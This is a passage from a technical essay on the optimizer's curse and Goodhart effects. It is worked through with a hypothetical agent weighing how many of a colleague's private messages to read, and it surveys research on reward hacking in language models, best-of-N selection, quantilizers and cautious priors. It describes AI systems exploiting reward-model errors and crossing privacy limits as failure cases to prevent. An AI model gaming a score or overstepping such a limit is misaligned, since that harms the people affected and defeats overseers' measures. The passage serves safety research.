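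The proof covers even very flat priors, which is puzzling because they barely correct the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that a flat prior is correct only if the options really differ enormously. Small errors then rarely change which option looks best, so there is little bias to remove. People usually choose a flat prior because they know little about the options, and in that case some of the bias remains.

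### Whether priors only move the problem

One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the correction only replaces one set of estimates with another. The new set still depends on somebody's view of the options and the errors, so it may hide old mistakes. Ben-Haim likewise asks where the analyst would get the probability distributions.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, develops the objection that any particular prior is often very hard to defend. For example, estimates of the value of programmes that treat light infections with certain intestinal worms extrapolate from a study in a place with much heavier infections, and apply a series of discounts. The analyst doubts that anyone can do this reliably, and recommends favouring options that look good under several models. A critic replies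 that any particular prior is just as hard to attack. Counting how many models favour an option doesn't avoid the curse, because the winner may have come out ahead through luck in the models.

For the agent with the messages, the strength of the objection depends on which error the prior is meant to correct. Once the agent has carried out a plan, it knows how personal the messages were and how useful the plan was. After enough jobs, it can compare its estimates with these results to learn how much plans differ and how large its errors are. It never gets to test its credence about the cutoff this way, so the objection applies fully to that credence.

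Even without past jobs, the agent can use the current list to estimate how much the plans differ. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 5. If the standard deviation of 100 estimates is also about 5, the plans probably hardly differ. If it is 7.1, the true positions probably have a standard deviation of about 5. Smith and Winkler recommend a *hierarchical* prior of this kind, which shrinks the estimates partly towards their average. The agent must still know the size of its errors. If it believes their standard deviation is 3 when it is 5, it will attribute too much of the variation to the plans. In the example where the best plan appeared at 65.6, it would correct the position to 68.8 instead of 74.5 and put the chance of crossing at 0.13 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent.

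Some newer methods depend less on the prior. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose one for companies that use the same online experiments to pick a product change and measure its effect. It reduces sensitivity to the prior by setting the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference on Winners*, construct confidence intervals that remain valid for whichever option is chosen from the data.

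Ben-Haim's alternative is to measure, without using probabilities, how wrong an estimate could be before the option fails a minimum requirement. If the requirement is a position of at most 83.4, the plan at 76 with an error of 2 can be off by 3.7 times its error, but the plan at 72 with an error of 10 by only 1.1 times. The agent should therefore prefer the first plan, as it did after shrinkage. But when all the errors are the same size, this rule picks the same plan as the raw estimates. In the list of 100 identical plans, the winner at 70.8 seems able to withstand an error of 2.5 standard deviations, which is exactly the error its estimate is likely to contain.

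### Safety margins at the chosen decision

Engineers face the same difficulty when they use a computer model to approximate a safety limit. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) study problems in which checking the true limit requires a slow simulation. One is designing a low-cost water network that keeps the pressure at every junction above a minimum. An optimizer searches for the cheapest design that a faster, learned model accepts.

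A common precaution is to measure the model's errors at a sample of random designs and add a margin that covers 90 per cent of them. Thind and colleagues prove that such a margin guarantees nothing about the design the optimizer picks. In their example, a design is a point (u, v) in a unit square and is safe if u + v is at most 1. The learned model leaves out u and requires only that v be at most 1, so its error is u. A margin of 0.9 covers 90 per cent of random points and tightens the requirement to v ≤ 0.1. But if larger values of both u and v save money, the optimizer always picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is unsafe because the sum is 1.1.

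They then tested the water network, a methane reactor and a chemical plant, with 200 different cost functions in each of five runs.

| | Reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe choices without a margin | 48.8% | 36.6% | 50.7% |
| Unsafe choices with the 90% margin | 48.5% | 35.2% | 48.5% |

The margin covered between 89 and 94 per cent of the errors at random points, as intended. In a further experiment on the reactor and the plant, its coverage at the optimizer's choices fell as low as 17 per cent. In almost every run, coverage was higher at random points equally close to the limit than at the chosen ones, so the main cause of the low coverage was the optimizer's selection rather than a general weakness of the model near the limit.

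To correct for the curse, they calibrate the margin on the optimizer's own choices. They run the optimizer on 300 new cost functions, check each chosen design with the slow simulation, and certify the margin only if at most 19 designs are unsafe. The target rate of 12 per cent would allow 36, but they set a stricter limit because, with 40 margins tested, some could pass by luck. They tried 22 of the certified margins on another 200 cost functions each, and the highest rate of unsafe choices was 5 per cent. The eight rejected margins they tried had rates between 13 and 20 per cent.

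The certificate holds only for the same optimizer and the same mix of cost functions. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulations, and the method also requires somebody to check the true limit. The agent with the messages could use the method on positions by taking the plans it chose for 300 past jobs and counting how often they turned out more intrusive than it had estimated. It could not count how often they crossed the cutoff, because it doesn't know where the cutoff is.

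### Accurate models that still mislead

Checking estimates against a second model may not help either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that used data to find a better policy and reported how much it would improve results. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. The usual defences were that the model was accurate (25 papers) or stable when refitted to different parts of the data (19 papers).

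Bastani and colleagues show that neither defence is enough. In one of their examples, a treatment's benefit rises linearly with the dose, then drops to zero over the last small stretch before the maximum. Suppose the benefit peaks at 100 units at 99 per cent of the maximum dose. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a typical error of only about 6 units. But it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero, and an optimizer that relies on it chooses that dose. A second line fitted to separate data would be identical, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

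This resembles an agent that has learned the value of reading messages from jobs well short of the cutoff. Its predictions may be excellent over the range it has experienced, but they give little information about what happens beyond it. Splitting the data removes errors due to chance, but not errors that every version of the model shares.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one, but the standard method still produced an estimated gain of about 60 per cent. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22 to 75 per cent. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are false. After they shared their criticism privately, one of the teams behind the published estimates produced new evidence of gains that doesn't rely on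 a model's predictions.

To get such evidence, researchers usually take people who were assigned at random and look only at those whose assignment matches what the new policy would have chosen. The outcomes for those people show how well the policy works. The agent has no such record for the cutoff.

### Re-estimating the choice and widening the margin

The simplest check is to estimate the chosen plan's position again. If the second estimate's error is independent and unbiased, choosing the plan based on the first estimate does not bias the second. For the plan that appeared at 70.8, the new estimate will be 83.4 on average. Averaging the two estimates would give 77.1 and keep half the bias, so the agent should either use the second estimate alone or shrink both using a prior it has reason to trust.

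The second estimate has to come from a different source, such as a colleague who samples other messages from the same folders, because running the same model again repeats its errors. The agent also has to limit how often it tries again. Suppose it will carry out a plan only if the second estimate is 75 or lower. A plan whose true value is 83.4 passes this test 4.7 per cent of the time. If the agent works down a list of such plans until one passes, there is a 62 per cent chance that it will accept one of the first 20.

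Estimating every plan twice can take a lot of work, and holding back some evidence for the second estimate makes the first choice less reliable. Re-examining only the few plans that look best takes less work, and errors in their estimates matter most.

If the agent can't get a second estimate and has no prior it trusts, it can add to the estimated position a margin that grows with the number of plans. The table gives two such margins for errors with a standard deviation of 5.

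| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the safest-looking plan, if all are equal | Margin that covers every plan's error with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

Adding 12.5 messages to the estimate for the safest-looking of 100 plans cancels the bias if all the plans are equally intrusive. If their true intrusiveness has a standard deviation of 5 messages, the average underestimate is 8.9 messages, so the margin is 3 to 4 messages larger than needed. The list should include every plan the agent considered, even those it dismissed quickly, because it would have chosen any of them if the estimate had been low enough.

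The margin grows slowly with the length of the list. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove a similar result for decisions such as choosing a maintenance schedule within a budget of crew hours. The possible error in the estimated chance of exceeding the budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Their method estimates the full range of crew hours each schedule might need, rejects schedules whose chance of exceeding the budget is above a cap, and picks the best of the rest. Checking only the average is not enough, because some strategies in their experiments stayed within the budget on average but had more than a 20 per cent chance of exceeding it.

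A standard bound of this kind shows the size of the effect. Suppose the agent simulates each of n options m times, independently, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that no option's true chance of crossing exceeds its simulated rate by more than t. It is enough to set:

t = √(ln(n/0.05) / (2m))

With 10,000 simulations per option, a 5 per cent cap should become a cap of 3.4 per cent on the simulated rate for 10 options, 3.1 per cent for 100 and 2.5 per cent for 10,000.

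This stricter cap protects the agent against chance errors in the simulations, but not against simulations that systematically understate the risk. Kim and Jang therefore also examine how far the risk can be underestimated before their guarantee fails. In the messages example, a curve centred on 100 when the evidence supports 90 would understate the risk in every simulation, and running more simulations would only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure.

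## When a wider search pushes the agent to the edge or past it

If an agent knows exactly how useful and how intrusive every option is, and its credence about the cutoff is sound, it avoids the optimizer's curse. But a longer list of options can still lead it to cross the cutoff, because the penalty for crossing stays the same size while the available gains may keep growing as the agent finds more options.

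### From 120 messages to 1,000

In the standard case the agent can read at most 120 messages, and it does best to stop at 83. The table shows what happens if the colleague's folders contain more.

| Messages available | Best number to read, K = 100 | Expected net value | Best number to read, K = 1,000 | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 83 | 78.5 | 73 | 69.5 |
| 178 | 83 | 78.5 | 73 | 69.5 |
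| 179 | 179 | 79.0 | 73 | 69.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 73 | 69.5 |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

By 130 messages the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it has crossed the cutoff. Each further message is still worth 1 unit and adds almost nothing to the expected wrongness, so the net value rises without limit. Once the folders hold 179 messages, reading all of them is worth more than stopping at 83, so adding the 179th message makes the agent read 179 messages instead of 83.

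A larger penalty K raises the number of messages at which the switch happens but doesn't prevent it. With K at 1,000, the switch happens at about 1,070 messages. To hold back an agent that can read 1,000 messages, K has to be at least about 930.

Forfeiture removes the jump in this example. If crossing the limit cancels the gain, reading all 1,000 messages is worth −100, so the agent stops at 80 however many messages there are. This works because the agent is almost certain that the limit is below 1,000. If it had more than about 16 per cent credence that there was no limit below 1,000, it would read everything even under forfeiture.

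A penalty of 5 units per message of overshoot also removes the jump, because the agent then loses more than it gains from each message past the cutoff. A probability cap removes the jump too, but a wider search still pushes the agent up to the edge. Suppose plans are scattered at random between 0 and 120 messages, and the agent picks the most intrusive one that a 5 per cent cap allows, which puts the limit at 83.6. With five plans to choose from, the agent ends up at about 64 on average. With 50 it ends up at about 81, and with 1,000 at 83.5, so almost every job carries nearly the full 5 per cent risk.

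### Whether the jump is a mistake

Given its inputs, the agent is right to read all 1,000 messages. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a similar case, in which a robot can move left or right along a row of squares. It knows that one of two squares earns a reward for each turn it spends there, and it thinks the left one is slightly more likely. Its best policy is to go left and stay there, even though it will earn nothing if the reward is on the right, because going back and forth would waste turns on the squares in between. Before anyone knew which square the robot would think more likely, supporters of either square would have accepted a policy of going to the more likely one and staying there.

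Armstrong thinks such behaviour alarms people because they know something about their goals that the calculation leaves out. He is willing to let a machine maximize if it considers the true goal and doesn't give it an unfairly low probability, if all the goals are on comparable scales, and if the calculation accounts for any diminishing returns. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth instead stresses that maximizing a simplified stand-in for what we value is harmful under some conditions, and he suggests that this makes decision theory hard to apply.

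The messages fail Armstrong's test because a fixed penalty does not depend on how far the agent goes past the cutoff. An agent that notices it is about to jump has therefore learned that its penalty is probably the wrong shape, and it should ask its principal again before acting.

### How fast the best option improves

The agent may also face a longer list of plans rather than a longer series of messages. Suppose every permitted plan is worth about zero and every other plan would certainly invade the colleague's privacy. With a penalty of 100, the agent gains by crossing the cutoff as soon as the list includes a forbidden plan worth more than 100.

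*Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random quantities, gives the rate at which the best forbidden plan improves. The answer depends on the tail of the distribution of gains. For N independent plans, the best gain grows roughly as follows:

- normal gains with standard deviation σ: σ × √(2 × ln N)
- exponential gains with mean m: m × ln N
- Pareto gains with exponent a: in proportion to N^(1/a)

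If gains follow a Pareto distribution with scale 1 and exponent a, the chance that a gain exceeds g is g^(−a). With an exponent of 2, one plan in 100 has a gain above 10 and one in 10,000 has a gain above 100. The table gives the median of the best plan's gain, which is the value that gain has an even chance of exceeding.

| Forbidden plans | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | Exponential, mean 10 | Pareto, exponent 2, scale 1 |
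|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 38 | 96 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 142 | 1,201 |
| Plans needed for an even chance of beating 100 | about 10²³ | about 15,000 | about 6,900 |

The Pareto plans are worth only 2 units on average and look the least tempting on a short list, but they are by far the most dangerous on a long one. With normal gains, the penalty of 100 still deters the agent even when it searches a million plans.

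Raising the penalty to 1,000 protects almost completely against exponential gains, since the agent would have to search about 10⁴³ plans to have an even chance of beating it. With Pareto gains, the agent would need to search only about 690,000 plans, a hundred times as many as before.

The example ignores that a wider search would normally find better permitted plans too. Suppose there are as many permitted plans as forbidden ones, with gains from the same distribution. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the best forbidden plan beats the best permitted one by more than 100. With normally distributed gains, that becomes even less likely as the lists grow, because the gains of the two best plans get closer together. With exponential gains, the chance stays at about 1 in 22,000 on any long list. With Pareto gains, it rises from under 1 per cent with 100 plans of each kind to 18 per cent with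 10,000 and 45 per cent with a million. A wide search is therefore dangerous mainly where a few options are worth far more than the rest, or where nearly all the new options it finds are forbidden.

### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

The same mathematics applies when developers of AI systems optimize a score that only approximates what they want. *Goodhart's law* is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether it holds depends largely on whether the quality or the score's error has the heavier tail.

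Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study language models trained with human feedback. Developers fit a *reward model* to people's judgements of the language model's answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward U is the true value V plus an error X. Suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1. If X has the same distribution, answers with a reward of at least 20 have an average true value of about 10. If X is Pareto with exponent 2, the average is about 0.1. In the Pareto case, nearly every very high reward comes from a huge error, and selecting harder moves the average true value back toward what it would be with no selection. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, and they call it *catastrophic Goodhart*.

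Developers usually try to prevent this with a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original's. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the trained model behaves like the original, except that one answer in 10,000 earns a reward of a million. Its average reward rises by about 100. If the original model's rewards followed the Pareto distribution in the table, the divergence would be a negligible 0.002 or so. If they followed the table's normal distribution, it would be about 500,000, because the original model would almost never produce such an answer.

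They then tested two reward models in practice. Each scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found only modest gains. These results suggest that the errors have light tails, but both reward models were fairly small, and samples of this size would not show an error that occurs once in a billion answers.

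The proofs that light tails are harmless assume that error and value are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. If value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, selecting on the score still improves value without limit, although the correlation between score and value disappears among the top scores. The paper also gives a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values. Beyond a high score m, the average value falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Raising m tenfold divides the value by 100 if b is 3 and by 1,000 if b is 4, so the lighter tail does more damage in this case. An agent has this kind of dependence between what it scores and what it leaves out if its most useful plans are useful because they are intrusive.

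### What happens as N grows

The most direct experiments use *best-of-N selection*, in which a system generates N candidates and uses the one that scores highest. If 5 per cent of candidates are bad but score above all the good ones, the chance of picking a bad one is 1 − 0.95^N. That is 5 per cent for one candidate, 51 per cent for 14 and 92 per cent for 50.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a test on this pattern in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and used a score that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The true reward rose and then collapsed as the number of candidates (N) grew. Even when the score was wrong about only the top 5 per cent of answers, with roughly 50 or more candidates, choosing more loosely among them gave a true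 reward about 10 per cent higher than best-of-N.

They also state a theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows, so that a developer can look for a single peak. This claim is too strong if the true reward can be any bounded function. Suppose an answer is good only if its score is between the 50th and 70th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. The chance of choosing a good answer is then 26 per cent with two candidates, 11 per cent with ten, 68 per cent with 200 and 14 per cent with 2,000. There is a single peak if quality rises with the score and then falls. A developer who doesn't know whether quality follows that pattern can't rule out a collapse at larger N, even if the system has kept improving up to N = 200.

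Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a critical size, and that extra search cannot remove the harm from an inaccurate score. If the score has a mean squared error of ε², no method can guarantee a result within ¼ × √(C × ε²) of the best policy. C measures how rarely the original model produces that policy's answers, so the guarantee is weakest where the best answers are rare. Their own method favours answers to which the original model gives high probability, and its performance does not decline as N grows.

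Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it also holds back unusual answers that are better. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model was trained to score, so they subtract a penalty from that answer's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers a small language model gave on three sets of reasoning problems, at the best N and then at N = 512.

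| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This is good evidence for the penalty, but it is also a sign that the reward model was weak on those sets. With a better reward model, search might have helped more and needed less caution.

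A study of robots comes closer to the agent's situation, because it scores usefulness and rule-breaking separately. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, simulated a robot arm on 60 tasks, such as placing fruit without touching nearby obstacles or a person's hand. A *verifier*, itself a simulation, predicted the result of each candidate movement. When the verifier was accurate, going from 1 to 75 candidates cut the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3 to 4.5 per cent. When the researchers added errors to its predictions, the overall share fell only to 9.1 per cent, and in some tasks violations rose. In one task, which the researchers selected because the effect was strong, the violation rate rose from 40 to 80 per cent as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 50.

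Khattar and colleagues also tried a rule that rejects every movement the verifier predicts to be unsafe and takes the most useful of the rest. When the predicted positions of objects were noisy, the number of unsafe movements the rule accepted rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The rule works like a very strict probability cap, and it fails for the same reason the agent's cap did with noisy estimates, which is that a filter can't remove dangers its predictions miss.

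### Limits on gains and penalties that scale

If the trouble comes from very large gains, the agent can cap the gains it counts. With 1,000 messages available and a penalty of 100, a cap of 150 units makes reading everything worth 50, so the agent stops at 83 again. In the example with the forbidden plans, where the best permitted plan is worth about zero, the cap has to be 100 or lower. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. They warn that the bound must apply to each answer's reward, because a model could still reach a bounded average through a few absurdly high scores.

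The drawback of a ceiling is that the agent no longer distinguishes among permitted plans above it. It would be indifferent between two harmless plans worth 200 and 2,000 units. If the gain levels off gradually instead, the agent still ranks the plans correctly, but large differences between them count for little.

Alternatively, the penalty can grow with the gain. Suppose a plan with gain g crosses the cutoff with probability p, and crossing costs K + c × g. The plan's expected net value is:

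g × (1 − c × p) − p × K

Forfeiture is the case where c is 1. It deters a plan that is certain to cross, but does little to deter one that is only likely to. A plan worth 10,000 units with a 90 per cent chance of crossing still has an expected net value of 910. With c at 20, no gain can justify a chance of crossing above 5 per cent. For very large gains, a scaled penalty therefore works as a cap of 1/c on the probability of crossing, and it has the same difficulties with combined acts as any such cap.

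It also makes the agent more cautious on ordinary jobs. In the standard case, c = 20 lowers the stopping point from 83 to 71 messages and lowers expected net value by about 8 units. When the penalty grows with the gain, most of it no longer measures harm to the colleague.

### Quantilizers

Another approach is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* for a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the proposal with the example of a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and may do so even if it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those people would ordinarily choose. It ranks the plans by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

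Suppose q is 1 per cent and the base consists of 10,000 equally likely plans. The quantilizer keeps the 100 most useful and picks one of them. Each plan's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 100, so the expected cost, whatever it consists of, can rise at most a hundredfold. In general:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

If one of the 10,000 plans invades the colleague's privacy and K is 100, a plan drawn from the base has an expected wrongness of 0.01, and one chosen by the quantilizer has an expected wrongness of at most 1. To use this bound, the agent only needs to know that ordinary plans rarely cross the cutoff, and it doesn't need a credence about where the cutoff is.

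Best-of-100 selection has the same guarantee, since the chance that any of 100 random plans crosses the cutoff is at most 100 times the chance for one. If the agent searched a million plans drawn from the same base, about 100 would be invasions. A maximizer would choose one of them if it were the most useful plan, while the quantilizer's risk would stay at 1 per cent.

The quantilizer gains less than an agent that picks the best plan it finds. With the Pareto gains from the table, the top 1 per cent of plans are worth 20 units on average, while the best of a million is typically worth about 1,200. If permitted plans also have such gains, the quantilizer gives up nearly all the benefit of a long search.

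A poor base distribution is a more serious problem. Suppose people who sort files read 60 private messages on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and reading more is always more useful. Given the agent's usual credence about the cutoff, about 10 per cent of them go too far. With q at 1 per cent, the guaranteed upper limit on the risk is then 1,000 per cent, so the guarantee is uninformative. The top 1 per cent of readers read 130 messages or more, so the quantilizer is almost certain to invade the colleague's privacy. With q at 50 per cent, it still crosses the cutoff about one time in five. Carey explains that the method relies on designers not overlooking mistakes they often make, and reading too much of other people's mail may be one. A base of people who never read more than 40 messages would be much safer, but choosing it means deciding in advance how much reading is clearly permitted.

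Carey also finds that, under some of the assumptions he considers, imitating the base is often best. Quantilizing outperforms imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average.

*Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. The robot study tested a similar method, *soft* best-of-N, which chooses at random but favours high scores. With 75 candidates and the best setting tried, it raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent when the verifier's simulated arm was too sluggish, and from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent when it was too responsive. With noise in the predicted positions, the share rose only from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent. No single setting was best for every kind of error, and choosing one requires some way to test the true result, which the agent with the messages does not have.

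### Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

An agent can also keep searching as widely as before but judge the danger of each option by the most worrying theory it still takes seriously. Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when this gives a guarantee. The agent starts with several theories of how the world works and updates its credence in each as evidence arrives. They prove that if the true theory starts with a credence of P, then with probability at least 1 − δ its credence never falls below δ × P. For example, if the true theory starts at 10 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its credence never falls below 0.5 per cent.

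The agent can therefore set a low threshold and treat every theory above it as plausible. The true theory is among them with high probability. If it is, the true chance of harm is no greater than the highest chance any of them gives, and the agent can refuse an act if that highest chance is too high.

Suppose the agent is unsure where to centre its credence about the cutoff. It thinks the right centre is 70 per cent likely to be 100 messages, 25 per cent likely to be 80 and 5 per cent likely to be 60, with a spread of 10 in each case. The table compares calculating expected wrongness from the average of the three curves with calculating it from the most cautious plausible curve, for a penalty of 100 and at most 120 messages.

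| Rule | Stops at | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 74 | 62 |
| Most cautious, if 5% counts as plausible | 43 | 43 |
| Most cautious, if it does not | 63 | 59 |

The cautious rule gives up 19 units if the 5 per cent theory counts as plausible and 3 if it doesn't, so the threshold for plausibility matters a great deal. An imaginative agent can always think of a theory on which even 20 messages are too many.

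Caution about which theory is right doesn't remove the jump either. With 1,000 messages available and a fixed penalty, reading everything is worth 900 under all three theories. The rule has to limit the probability of harm, as in the proofs. If that probability is capped at 5 per cent under the most cautious theory, the agent stops at 43 messages, however many are available.

In the setting Bengio and colleagues study, evidence can discredit false theories, so an agent that starts out very cautious may be able to relax. The agent with the messages gets no evidence about where the cutoff lies, so its most cautious theory stays as plausible as it was at the start, and the agent gives up the 19 units on every job.
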